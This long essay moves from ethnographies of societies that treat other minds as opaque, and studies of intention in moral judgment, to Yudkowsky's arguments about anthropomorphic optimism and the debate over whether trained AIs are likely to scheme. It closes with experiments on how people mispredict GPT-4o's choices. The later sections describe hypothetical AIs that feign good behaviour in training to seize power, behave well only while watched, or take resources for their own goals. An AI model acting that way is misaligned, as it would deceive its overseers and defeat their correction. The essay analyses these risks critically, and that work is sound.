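An Urapmin woman traditionally starts a marriage by naming the man she wants. To do this, she first has to find a man who will listen and officially confirm what she said. This is hard for her to ask and shameful for him to agree to. When the Urapmin became Protestants, they had to confess their sins sincerely. Robbins heard of several people who nearly killed themselves out of shame after confessing. Even the pastors and deacons who hear confessions try to distance themselves from what they are told.

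Schieffelin (2008), in *Speaking Only Your Own Mind*, describes how children in Bosavi, also in Papua New Guinea, learn such rules. Adults don't guess what a small child's unclear words mean. They tell the child what to say to other people, choosing words that suit the situation rather than the child's supposed wishes. Children may repeat what someone has said if they name the speaker. But if a child says somebody is sad, an adult may correct her by saying that the person is crying.

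Eve Danziger found that the Mopan Maya of Belize call a false statement a lie even if the speaker believed it. If a man sincerely tells his neighbor that the road is clear, but a tree has fallen across it, by this rule he has lied. The rule is less strange from the neighbor's point of view, since he is misled whether or not the man was sincere.

The Ku Waru, whom Rumsey studied, hold that people's thoughts differ but their minds work in similar ways. They also state projection as a principle, saying that lovers can read each other's thoughts because both are thinking the same thing. In terms of the earlier example of the lender and her neighbor, the Ku Waru doubt that they know another person's beliefs and wants, but they don't doubt that he turns them into decisions much as they would.

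### How the Korowai deal with one another

Rupert Stasch, who has worked with the Korowai of Indonesian Papua since 1995, gives the fullest account of life under such a doctrine. About 4,000 Korowai live in 500 square miles of forest. In *Anarchists for the State*, Stasch explains that until recently they lived in single or paired houses on some 200 clan territories, so that nobody could tell them what to do. When he asked why someone had done something, or what she would do next, people often replied "She has her own thoughts" or "It's not as though we share the same mind!" He interprets these answers as respect for her right to decide and speak for herself.

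The Korowai have several ways to get along without such guesses. They often announce their own plans, partly to stop others from speculating, and they try to learn other people's plans by talking to them. Someone who wants good relations with another person gives food or goods, which everyone can see. Stasch's *Expression Is Transaction* reports that a person who wrongs someone is responsible for repairing the relationship.

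Ritual rules cover relationships that are especially likely to cause trouble. A man and his mother-in-law must avoid seeing each other. Houses had a wall down the middle for this reason, and if one of them is seated when the other approaches, the seated one turns their back. By avoiding her, the man acknowledges that he has intruded on her relationship with her daughter and remains in her debt. She can tell whether he follows the rule without knowing how he feels about her.

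But the Korowai also attribute thoughts to others quite freely in some situations. They readily suspect other people of thinking badly of them, even without evidence. And in 2017, the founders of one new village chose its name to influence what an official would think. They had waited years for help from the head of their local government, called a Regent in Indonesia, and decided to seek help from a different Regent 130 miles away. They named the village *Miskin*, Indonesian for "poor" or "poverty". One man explained to Stasch that the new Regent would wonder why they had chosen that name. They would tell him that the first Regent had given them nothing, and he would then think, "Okay, no problem. I will give to them."

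Stasch suggests that this approach intrudes less on the Regent's autonomy because the villagers lower themselves and let him reach the conclusion by his own reasoning. He also points out that Korowai have long used this method, giving children names such as "Famine" and "Houseless". People who describe themselves as lacking something invite others to feel love or pity and to share what they have.

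The villagers therefore seem to have expected a distant official to respond as another Korowai would. They explain international tourism in a similar way, saying that tourists have heard how few goods the Korowai own and come to share their own out of love. In both cases, the Korowai seem to be projecting onto people they know little about. The villagers' prediction was probably never tested, because local officials disliked the name and replaced it before the Regent could hear of it.

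### Answering for what happened

Many societies have also held people responsible for what they did, whatever they meant to do, which lawyers call strict liability. Among the Suku of Congo, a killer's side had to hand over two slaves whether the death was planned or accidental. The Eastern Toraja of Indonesia were somewhat more lenient. A man who fatally cut his companion's leg while the two were fishing for eels at night, thinking it was an eel, paid two buffaloes.

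Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, looked for strict liability in ethnographies of 146 societies. They found enough information on 38, of which 16 clearly had strict liability, 10 had it in part and 12 did not. Most of the clear evidence concerns killings, so these societies may have treated lesser harms differently.

Curtin and colleagues explain how requiring the same payment for accidental and intentional killings can keep the peace. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. Everyone can see the body, but the killer's relatives are sure it was an accident, while the victim's relatives are sure it was murder. Nobody nearby is neutral, because everyone belongs to one side or the other. Since the payment is the same either way, the clans can settle without agreeing about what the killer was thinking.

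Close ties can also make people reliable even when nobody understands them. Curtin and colleagues argue that in a society built around large kin groups, the best way to judge whether to trust a man is to count the relatives and obligations you share. Even if he is inclined to steal, he has too much to lose if the people he depends on abandon him. The woman who lent money to a compulsive gambler would be safer in such a society. If his brothers had to pay his debts, they would have a reason to keep cash out of his hands, which a written contract doesn't give anyone. She would still have to predict what his brothers would do, but she would no longer need to understand him.

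Fieldwork provides good evidence that people can base trust on conduct and enforceable obligations. It is much harder to find out whether people who do this also think less about intentions.

### Less mindreading, or less talk about it

Robbins came closest to arguing that the Urapmin had not been reading one another's minds. If they had, he reasoned, they should have found it easier to learn to speak sincerely and to treat other people's words as evidence of their thoughts. He also acknowledged the objection that their difficulty might show only what people were used to doing in public. Besides, listening to a confession takes very little mindreading, because the speaker says what is on his mind. The listeners' discomfort suggests that they understood what they heard very well.

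Webb Keane, Alessandro Duranti and others favor the view that people in these societies silently infer intentions, as people do elsewhere, but consider it intrusive to say what they infer. Much of the ethnography supports this view. Schieffelin writes that people in Bosavi obviously interpret one another's inner states. Adults there also correct children for naming other people's feelings, so the children must be trying to infer them. Korowai often refused to answer Stasch's questions about other people's reasons, but at other times they told him. *Social opacity and the dynamics of empathic in-sight* (2008) describes how the Tzotzil Maya of Mexico try to discern the feelings and motives that others hide from them. Douglas Hollan and Jason Throop reviewed a range of these studies in 2011 and found that none supported a literal reading of the doctrine that other minds are unknowable.

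It seems clear, then, that people with opacity doctrines do read minds, though they may do it less often than other people. An ethnographer can't easily tell, because a woman who silently imagines herself in her neighbor's place looks just like one who doesn't. For the same reason, fieldwork could never show that nobody in a society simulates.

### Intentions in moral judgment

Psychologists have tried to measure the difference by asking how much intentions matter when people judge wrongdoing. Most of this research comes from the United States and Europe (Barrett and Saxe, 2021), but *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small traditional societies, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

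Each participant heard four stories, in which someone hit another person, stole a bag, poisoned a well or broke a food taboo. In some versions he acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants then rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect his reputation.

Overall, intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by five. If half of the participants judged an accident to be at least "bad", for example, about 83% would say the same of a deliberate act. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft but by only 1.5 for food taboos. Its effect was strongest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. In two societies, intent had no statistically significant overall effect. One was Yasawa, a Fijian island where people consider other minds unknowable. The other was the Himba, herders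 in Namibia, who live far from the Pacific societies known for such doctrines, so an opacity doctrine is probably not the only possible cause.

These stories reveal little about how often people infer intentions, because they stated or strongly hinted at what the person intended. A lender may know why her neighbor failed to repay her and still think he owes her the money. The blog post *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* argues that Barrett and colleagues provided too little ethnography to interpret the answers, and that a richer account would cast doubt on comparing the numbers at all. Calling an act "bad" may not mean the same thing in Yasawa as in Los Angeles.

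Curtin and colleagues reanalyzed the same data to see whether kinship could explain the differences. They scored each society on nine practices, such as cousin marriage, clans and shared ownership of land. In a society with an average score, people judged deliberate theft 0.94 standard deviations more harshly than accidental theft. In a society that scored one standard deviation higher, the gap was 0.41. The gap also shrank for hitting and poisoning, but not reliably for food taboos.

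This result rests on only ten societies, and the statistical model doesn't allow for other reasons why intent might matter more in one society than in another, so it probably makes the relationship look more precise than it is. Some societies also fit the relationship better than others. The Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea have some of the most intensive kinship in the sample, but the gap between their judgments of deliberate and accidental harms was 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 in Yasawa and 1.35 in Los Angeles. Curtin and colleagues nonetheless describe the Sursurunga as judging the two about equally. In the ethnographies, societies with more intensive kinship were somewhat more likely to have strict liability, but this could easily be due to chance.

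### Accidents and failed attempts in Fiji

McNamara, Willard and colleagues designed a better test of the doctrine's influence in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*. They compared 151 people from Yasawa with 219 Fijians of Indian descent, who also value family and community highly but have no rule against discussing other people's thoughts, and with 561 Americans and Canadians. Participants judged accidents, in which someone caused harm without meaning to, and failed attempts, in which someone meant harm but caused none. The table shows how judgments of failed attempts differed from those of accidents, in points on a scale from −2 to +2.

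| | How bad | How deserving of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | 0.20 less | 0.15 less |
| Indo-Fijians | 0.85 more | 0.55 more |
| North Americans | 0.50 more | 0.46 more |

Only the Yasawans thought the accident was worse, and the difference was small. They still took intentions into account, judging deliberate harm to be 0.29 points worse than accidental harm. The contrast with the Indo-Fijians makes it unlikely that a general emphasis on community explains the result.

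The Yasawans may also have doubted that the accidents were accidents. When asked whether the person had acted on purpose, they answered near the middle of the scale on average, while the other two groups said more clearly that it was an accident. McNamara and colleagues mention that some people in Yasawa blame illness and death on sorcery, and may suspect a hidden intention behind any misfortune. If so, they judged accidents harshly because they inferred an intention that wasn't in the story, rather than because they ignored the person's mind.

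In a second study, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would or would not want from them, and then judged similar stories. Yasawans also made the same kind of list for their ancestor spirits. Yasawans who had listed thoughts judged failed attempts 0.76 points worse and 0.97 points more deserving of punishment than those who had listed actions. The two Yasawan groups' judgments of accidents did not reliably differ, and neither did the Canadians' judgments.

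Curtin and colleagues see this as evidence that Yasawans normally think less about intentions. If they had been considering intentions all along and leaving them out of their answers, a reminder to think about thoughts should have made no difference. But the task that reminded them also asked whether God would punish them for their thoughts, and how. Someone who has just described punishments for bad thoughts may be more willing to punish a bad intention, even if she had noticed it before and considered it none of her business.

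### Tests of false belief

Curtin and colleagues describe another study by McNamara's team, in which indigenous Fijian adults were less likely than Indo-Fijians or North Americans to predict someone's actions from that person's false belief. This is probably the best evidence that an opacity doctrine affects how people predict behavior, and not just what they say about wrongdoing. The indigenous Fijians also reported thinking less about other people's mental states, but anyone who respects the doctrine might say that whether or not it was true.

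Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble gave children in Samoa a version of the test with Maxi and his chocolate. Most did not pass until they were about eight, roughly three years later than children in the original experiment. Children in Vanuatu also tend to pass late. But the test usually asks a child to tell an adult what someone with a mistaken belief will do. A child who has learned not to guess at other people's thoughts might hesitate to answer, or might give the safe answer by pointing to where the object really is.

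Researchers can partly avoid this problem by measuring where young children look, or for how long, instead of asking them what someone thinks. In 2013, Clark Barrett and his colleagues used such tests in three traditional societies, one of them in Fiji, and found that children showed signs of understanding false beliefs at a much earlier age than in tests that question them. This fits the view that opacity doctrines mainly restrict what people say. However, some psychologists doubt that looking times measure an understanding of beliefs, because a child may just have learned to associate a person with an object and a place.

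## The argument that most possible minds are unlike ours

The Ku Waru doubt that they know what a neighbor is thinking, but they assume that his mind works much like their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute on the dangers of advanced AI, has written at length about cases where that assumption is false. His essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008) is about predicting any process that arrives at one result out of a great many possible ones, whether or not it thinks, such as natural selection or a program that searches for good chess moves. He argues that people predict these processes by asking how they themselves would get the same result, and so overlook results they would never have chosen.

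### Options that never come to mind

Suppose a tribe expects food to run short. Someone may propose that each couple have only one child until things improve. She won't propose that everyone hop on one leg, which would be useless, or that everyone have as many children as possible and then eat each other's daughters, because neither idea would occur to her. There are too many possible actions to consider one by one, so a useful brain has to come up mostly with ones that are good by its owner's standards.

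Someone who asks herself how she would keep a population small gets a short list of options that her own preferences have already filtered. A process with different standards will reach the options in a different order and may stop at one that she would never have thought of.

She can make this mistake even if she knows exactly what the other process selects for. In the earlier notation, she has the right wants *w* but applies her own *f* to them. She would be less likely to make this mistake with Dennett's suspension bridge, since a bridge doesn't seem to be solving a problem.

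Suppose there are 1,000 ways to keep a population small, and a person thinks of the ten she likes best. If another process is equally likely to arrive at any of the 1,000, there is a 1% chance its solution is on her list. That is a strong assumption, because some solutions are much easier to reach than others, and the same ones may be easy for both.

### Foxes that were supposed to have fewer cubs

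Yudkowsky's main example comes from biology. Before 1966, Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and others believed that predators restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. But a fox with fewer cubs passes on fewer copies of its genes. The proposed explanation was group selection. If foxes live in mostly separate groups, the groups that overbreed will starve, and foxes from the restrained groups will move into the empty territory.

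This could work in principle, but the unrestrained foxes in a group also eat the rabbits that the restrained ones leave. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* gives the condition for restraint to spread as

*C*/*B* < *F*<sub>ST</sub>

where *C* is the cost to the restrained fox, *B* is the benefit to its neighbors, and *F*<sub>ST</sub> is the average relatedness between a fox and those neighbors. If the relatedness is 0.05, each cub that a fox forgoes has to result in more than 20 extra cubs among its neighbors.

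The essay also describes a simulation in which altruism lowers an animal's fitness by 3% and purely altruistic groups do twice as well as purely selfish ones. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the animals that die. Altruistic and selfish animals coexist under these conditions, but doubling either the group size or the fitness loss lets the selfish ones take over completely.

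In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade created favorable conditions for group selection in his laboratory. He kept flour beetles in many separate groups, and every 37 days he used the smallest groups to found new ones. In Yudkowsky's telling, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than to breed less. Yudkowsky thinks biologists could have foreseen something like this if they had not started from the outcome they found beautiful.

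### What Wade's beetles did

Wade's own results are more complicated. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the populations he had selected for large groups averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small groups averaged 20. It also reports that cannibalism was more common in the populations selected for small groups.

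But Wade's 1976 paper describes several routes to a small population. In some of the small groups, the beetles ate more of the young than beetles in the control groups, which Wade had not selected by size. In others, they took longer to mature or laid fewer eggs. On average, though, adults from the small groups ate fewer eggs and larvae than adults from the controls. The paper doesn't report that the adults singled out females.

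Laying fewer eggs is close to what the group selectionists had predicted, so their solution was one of those that evolved. Their mistake was to think of only that one. This supports Yudkowsky's point about short lists, but not his stronger claim that selecting for small groups "of course" would not produce restraint.

The control groups also shrank, from more than 200 beetles to about 50. Ordinary selection among individuals was already reducing the numbers, so a group could become small without any beetle sacrificing anything. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether animals would evolve restraint at their own expense.

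Laboratory experiments support group selection more than Yudkowsky's 2008 essay suggests. He also writes there that it is nearly impossible for group selection to overcome selection among individuals. Goodnight's *Multilevel selection* (2005) lists a dozen sets of experiments, all of which found a significant response to group selection, usually larger than biologists had expected from the classic models. One likely reason is that genes in those models had simple, separate effects, whereas the size of a beetle population, for example, also depends on how the beetles interact.

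More evidence has accumulated since. According to Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026), a review that Wade co-wrote found 280 studies documenting selection at more than one level at once, although studies that found no such effect may have gone unpublished. This evidence doesn't support the group-selection explanation for the foxes, and Goodnight himself calls using group selection to explain self-regulating populations a dismal failure. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, biologists still dispute whether group selection produces traits that exist for the good of the group.

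Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought he was attacking a theory that had since regained support. One commenter replied in the thread *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?* that his target was the bias that produced the original hypothesis, not group selection in general. That is fair, and *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* acknowledges the revival, but the example is less one-sided than he made it seem.

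An experiment with hens illustrates the point about prediction better. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes how William Muir, an animal breeder, tried to increase egg production. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, production fell, because the best layers were often hens that attacked their neighbors and kept them from laying. When he bred from all the hens in the best cages, production rose by 160% in six generations. Indiana University reports that the share of hens dying from aggressive pecking fell from 68% to under 9%.

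Someone who knew only that Muir wanted more eggs would have predicted the first result wrongly. To get it right, she would have had to ask which hens lay more than their cage mates, and why. The second result is just as important. Selection was equally blind in both cases, but in the second it produced peaceful hens, so a process that works nothing like a human mind can still produce what people hope for if it selects for the right thing.

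### The same mistake in disguise

The group selectionists argued that natural selection would favor foxes that had fewer cubs, because those foxes would leave more descendants in the long run. Hardly any biologist would say that foxes have fewer cubs to be considerate, but Yudkowsky thinks the group selectionists' argument was a more respectable form of the same mistake. In his view, they chose the outcome they preferred and only then looked for a reason why natural selection, which is indifferent to human preferences, would produce it.

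He suggests that the habit comes from politics. To win support for a plan, people argue that it also serves everyone else's interests, and they argue more persuasively when they believe it. Two readers doubted that sincere people are more persuasive. Whatever its origin, the habit works only on listeners who can respond to reasons, and nothing in natural selection can respond to them.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, for example, a reader called Roko argued that if the structure of the universe implies objective values, a significant fraction of possible minds will come close to them. Roko also worried about rationalizing values he already held, and thought that the objective values probably left out romance and child-rearing. Commenters also discussed strategies that would be useful to many different minds, and Yudkowsky replied that minds can share useful strategies without sharing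 values. He imagined one AI that wants only to make paperclips and another that wants only to make cheesecakes. Both want to survive and to control as many resources as possible, but each would prefer that the other didn't exist.

An argument with a pleasant conclusion may still be right, and someone who has learned to distrust such arguments could come to favor unpleasant predictions for equally poor reasons. Finding out where a prediction came from is a reason to check it again, but it doesn't show that it is false.

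Another reader pointed out that people facing shortages have often enslaved their neighbors and killed unwanted children. He said Yudkowsky had been too optimistic about human beings in assuming that a tribe would agree on fair limits. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that the crueler plan wouldn't occur to his readers and hadn't occurred to the group selectionists. But the exchange shows that a predictor can overlook even what other people do. A different upbringing may be enough to change which options come to mind.

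### From possible minds to probable ones

The idea of a space of possible minds is older than these essays. The philosopher Aaron Sloman published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* in 1984. He wanted researchers to study the many ways in which infants, adults, other animals and machines differ, instead of arguing about where to draw a single line between things with minds and things without. He was proposing a research program and didn't estimate which minds people were likely to build.

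In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Yudkowsky considers all the minds that a trillion bits of information could describe. A trillion bits can be arranged in 2 to the power of a trillion ways. Most of these arrangements would not describe a working mind, but even a tiny fraction of them is an enormous number. He argues that any claim that all possible minds share some trait therefore has an enormous number of chances to be false.

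Human minds would occupy a very small part of the space of possible minds, because people inherit nearly the same mental machinery. An AI doesn't have to share it. People's machinery is so similar because complex abilities have to evolve in small steps, with each part becoming nearly universal before others come to depend on it. Suppose a complex mental ability required ten genes that were useful only together, and half the population carried each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so the ability would rarely help anyone.

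The best-known claim about goals is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. So a very capable AI could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is really worth wanting and be moved by it. But it is hard to see why a machine that understood human values would have to adopt them.

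Three different claims are easy to run together here:

1. Human minds are a small region of the space of possible minds.
2. An AI could lie far outside that region.
3. An AI probably will lie far outside it.

The first two are plausible, though how small the region looks depends on what one measures. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us but had nearly identical brains.

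Even if most possible minds are unlike ours, it doesn't follow that a mind someone builds will probably be unlike ours. Nearly all possible strings of a thousand letters are gibberish, but nearly all pages in a library make sense, because people write them to be understood. Suppose there are a million possible minds, of which 100 are humanlike. If every mind is equally likely to be built, the chance of getting a humanlike one is 0.01%. If the building method makes each humanlike mind 100,000 times as likely as each of the others, the chance is about 91%.

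Bostrom gave three ways to predict an AI's goals despite the orthogonality thesis, rather than treating them as a random draw from the space of possible minds. Its designers might succeed in giving it the goals they intended, it might inherit goals from a human brain that it copies, or it might pursue some intermediate goals because they help with almost any final one. He also thought that a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build in than humanlike values. This supports the third claim, but the argument is about engineering and doesn't depend on counting possible minds.

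The second claim already matters to someone trying to predict an AI. If she can't tell whether the AI is humanlike, she should give less weight to what she would do, just as she should with a stranger who may not belong to her population.

### Can counting tell us what training produces?

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disputed the inference from what is possible to what is probable in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly criticized an argument in Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) about AI systems that behave well in training only to gain power later. According to that argument, many different goals would give an AI a reason to do this, while relatively few would make it behave well for the intended reasons, so a scheming AI seems more likely on a simple count.

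Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose researchers train a network to tell cats from dogs in photographs. The great majority of functions that label the training photographs correctly fail on new ones. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail, yet trained networks usually do well on new photographs. The count leaves out the fact that training makes some functions much more likely than others.

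Evan Hubinger, who had made a similar argument about deceptive AI, answered that they were counting the wrong things and should count the programs or network settings that produce a function. Suppose programs are 100 bits long. If a general rule for recognizing cats takes 20 bits, the other 80 can vary freely, so 2<sup>80</sup> programs carry it out. If a program that memorizes the photographs needs 90 bits, only 2<sup>10</sup> programs carry out each version of it. Counted this way, programs that use the general rule can easily outnumber those that memorize, and the parallel with the photographs no longer counts against the argument.

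This is a good reply to the example, but accepting it means accepting much of Belrose and Pope's point, because the conclusion now depends mostly on the way of counting. Hubinger's version needs evidence about which goals take the fewest bits to specify. A network that has learned to predict human writing may already represent what people want in considerable detail, so a goal that uses this information might take few additional bits, even though making paperclips sounds simpler than human values. Actual training may also favor some programs for reasons other than simplicity.

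Carlsmith had already said that he put more weight on a looser version of the argument. In this version, many kinds of goals would lead to scheming, so people should take the possibility seriously unless they have a good reason to expect training to avoid them all. This seems a sensible reason not to dismiss the risk. But if it is used to argue that scheming is likely, it has the same weakness as the exact count, because it depends on how one divides goals into kinds.

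Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more on how training works in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Training rewards behavior, and many different motives can produce the same behavior in training. Their main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who found energy-rich food, but their descendants came to like ice cream and even sweeteners with almost no energy. Someone who knew only what selection had favored could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's wants to be related to its training in similarly unpredictable ways.

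They then argue that free and flourishing people would not be the most efficient way to satisfy most of the strange goals an AI might end up with. This second step again depends on what most goals are like. It is stronger than an argument that only counts possible goals, because the first step gives a reason to think that developers can't choose which goals an AI ends up with. But a result can be unpredictable in detail without being random. People's taste for ice cream is an odd result of selection for finding energy, but most people still eat enough to live.

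Belrose and Pope's point about training seems especially relevant to language models, which learn from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book's online supplement that the machinery for predicting people need not be the machinery for being like them. Someone who learns to predict what drunk people will say doesn't get drunk. This shows that imitation isn't enough to establish likeness, but it doesn't show that likeness is improbable. (How humanlike trained models turn out to be is a matter for experiments.)

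Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested in 2022 that breeding animals is a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders watch the results and change what they select for. He thought that people bred this way for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, at least within the current range of human abilities, but that the method might break down far beyond it.

Muir's hens support both sides of this dispute. His first method produced aggressive hens, even though he measured exactly what he wanted to increase. His second method worked better, and he could tell because dead hens and missing eggs were easy to count. An AI that behaved well only while someone was checking would be harder to correct. Breeders also start with animals whose brains resemble ours in many ways, whereas developers start training a new network from random numbers. So Christiano's comparison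 is a good reason to doubt that training must fail, but a weaker reason to expect it to succeed.

### Expecting a villain

Projection can also make people expect the worst. In another 2008 work, a chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky points to old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists gave the monster a strange body but assumed it would be attracted to women as a human might be. Stories in which robots resent their servitude and rebel also give nonhuman minds human feelings. Someone who expects an AI to rebel may be imagining how she would feel if she had to work without pay or rest.

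The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has made a more careful argument for expecting an AI to seek power. He argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection as they compete, and that this will give them the instincts for self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources that evolved animals have. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, dispute this. One possible reason for doubt is that selection made Muir's hens more or less aggressive depending on how he chose the parents.

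An AI could be dangerous without having a human villain's motives. The paperclip maker in Yudkowsky's reply to Roko doesn't hate anyone or enjoy power, but it would still take people's resources to make paperclips. An observer might not be able to tell its behavior from a tyrant's until she tried to influence it. Flattery, appeals to pride or the offer of a comfortable retirement might sway a tyrant, but they wouldn't work on a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips.

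## Experiments in which people predict what an AI will choose

Researchers can test how well people predict a mind that may be unlike their own by asking them what a language model will choose, then giving the model the same problem. A study by He and colleagues used this method with the prisoner's dilemma, the beauty contest and seven other economic problems.

In January 2025 the researchers recruited 300 Americans online, who first made all nine choices themselves for real money. Besides playing the two games, participants bet on gambles, gave tokens to strangers and decided how much extra they wanted for waiting another month to be paid. They then learned that an AI chatbot had faced the same problems on behalf of a human user. They read its instructions and predicted its average choice, earning 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The researchers didn't tell them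 that the chatbot was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

### Expecting the AI to choose as people do

The table gives averages for six of the nine problems.

| Problem | People's choice | Prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Guess in the beauty contest | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 |
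| The same, when the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Tokens wanted in 60 days instead of 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 |

The last column measures how far the predictions had moved from people's choices towards the AI's. If *H* is the average human choice, *M* the model's choice and *P* the average prediction, then

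*r* = |*P* − *H*| ÷ (|*P* − *H*| + |*P* − *M*|)

An *r* of 0 means that participants expected the AI to choose just as people do, and an *r* of 1 means that they predicted its choices perfectly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average prediction was 6.2 points from the human rate of cooperation and 41.1 points from GPT-4o's, so *r* is 6.2 ÷ (6.2 + 41.1), or 0.13. Across all nine problems, *r* was between 0.08 and 0.20. He and colleagues call the error of expecting an AI to choose as people do "anthropomorphic projection".

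The formula ignores direction, which makes one row look better than it is. People bet 32 tokens on the gamble and expected the AI to bet 36, but it bet 12. Their prediction was further from the AI's bet than their own bet was, yet it still scored 0.15. In the other eight problems, people's predictions differed from their own choices in the direction of the AI's choice.

The rows for the two games are also weaker evidence than they seem, because both average predictions were close to 50, which is what someone with no idea what the AI would do might answer. The rows about giving are more convincing. Participants expected the AI to give away 32 tokens out of 100, apparently because they had human generosity in mind. An uninformed guess of 50 would have been almost exactly right.

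The size of the prediction error also depends on the model. The researchers gave the same problems to three other models, and the rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 93% for GPT-4o mini. The prediction of 51% was nearly perfect for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers had committed to GPT-4o in advance, so they didn't pick it to make people look bad. But the result is about one old model, and they recorded its first answer without letting it reason. Newer models that reason first may choose differently. Some models from 2026 seem to guess close to 0 in a beauty contest, so a prediction of 49 would be even further off for them.

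### Expecting the AI to choose as one does oneself

The participants also disagreed with each other about the AI, and their own choices partly explain how. He and colleagues call this second error self-projection and measure it with a slope, *ρ*. Together, the two errors give a typical participant's prediction:

prediction = *H* + *r*(*M* − *H*) + *ρ*(own choice − *H*)

In the prisoner's dilemma, *ρ* was 0.15. A typical cooperator expected the AI to cooperate 58% of the time, and a typical defector expected 43%. In the other problems, *ρ* was between 0.35 and 0.49. For example, someone who gave a stranger 10 more tokens than average expected the AI to give about 3.5 more.

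To check whether participants were just repeating the numbers they had entered a few minutes earlier, the researchers had them predict the AI's choice in a tenth problem they had not faced themselves, which was how many of 200 tokens to give away. Participants who had given more out of 100 also expected the AI to give more out of 200. The amount they had given explained 18% of the variation in predictions, while the amount they had bet on the gambles explained less than 4%. They seem to have attributed their own generosity to the AI, as we would expect if they had imagined making the new choice themselves, though they could also have reasoned from a general idea of how generous people are.

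GPT-4o's choices didn't depend on who was predicting them, so participants who expected different things can't all have been right. But Dawes's defense of projection applies here too, since a person may think there is some chance that the AI chooses as people do. If she knows nothing else and puts that chance at *s*, her own choice justifies a gap of *s* × 33 points. The measured gap of 15 points corresponds to an *s* of 0.45. That isn't an absurd initial estimate for a system trained on human writing, although it misled people about GPT-4o.

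In September 2025, the researchers had 300 new participants predict other people instead of an AI. Projection onto the AI was on average 0.87 times as strong as projection onto people, with the ratio ranging from 0.63 to 1.24 across problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ratio was 0.67, and cooperators' and defectors' predictions about human partners differed by 22 points.

The new group's average predictions were much more accurate. The group expected 56% of people to cooperate, and 55% did. This is weak evidence that individuals predicted well, because if everyone predicted that others would choose as they did themselves, the individual errors would cancel out and the average prediction would equal the average choice. When people project onto an AI in the same way, their average prediction is still off by the difference between the AI and the average person.

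These gaps are relevant to Krueger's theory that people cooperate because they expect the other player to do the same. With these payoffs, a player gains by cooperating only if her own choice changes her estimate of the other player's cooperation by at least 50 points. The average gap was less than half that for human partners, and smaller still for the AI. A few participants may have projected far more strongly than the rest, but projection alone probably can't explain why more than half of the participants cooperated.

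Using AI more did not seem to help. Participants who used it at least two days a week, or paid for it, were no more accurate than the rest, and they projected about as much. The estimate for frequent users is imprecise, though, and their projection could be weaker by as much as two-fifths. Experience might teach people little about this because someone who asks a chatbot to improve her emails every day doesn't find out how much money it would give to a stranger.

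### When a better AI leaves its users worse off

Mistaken predictions matter most when people let an AI decide for them. In a mathematical model by He and colleagues, a user can accept a default option without thinking, study the problem and choose well, or let the AI decide. Her loss is the squared distance between the choice made and the best choice for her, plus a penalty for any effort.

Suppose a user has to decide how much to give to a charity. Her usual donation typically misses the best amount by $10. The AI misses by $21, but because of anthropomorphic projection she underestimates its error by half (*r* = 0.5). She thinks it misses by $10.50, so she doesn't use it. Then the developer improves the AI so that it misses by $19. She now thinks it misses by $9.50 and lets it decide whenever studying the charity seems like too much trouble. In those cases, improving the AI has raised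 her typical error from $10 to $19. A user who knew the real errors would not have used either version.

Self-projection can also leave a user with more unusual preferences better off than one with more typical preferences, because she can see that the AI doesn't suit her. Suppose the AI always chooses what is best for the average user, and each user's *ρ* is 0.4. A woman whose best choice differs from the average by $15 expects the AI to miss her best choice by only 60% of that, or $9, so she uses it and misses by $15. A woman who differs by $20 expects the AI to miss by $12, so she gives her usual amount instead and misses by $10.

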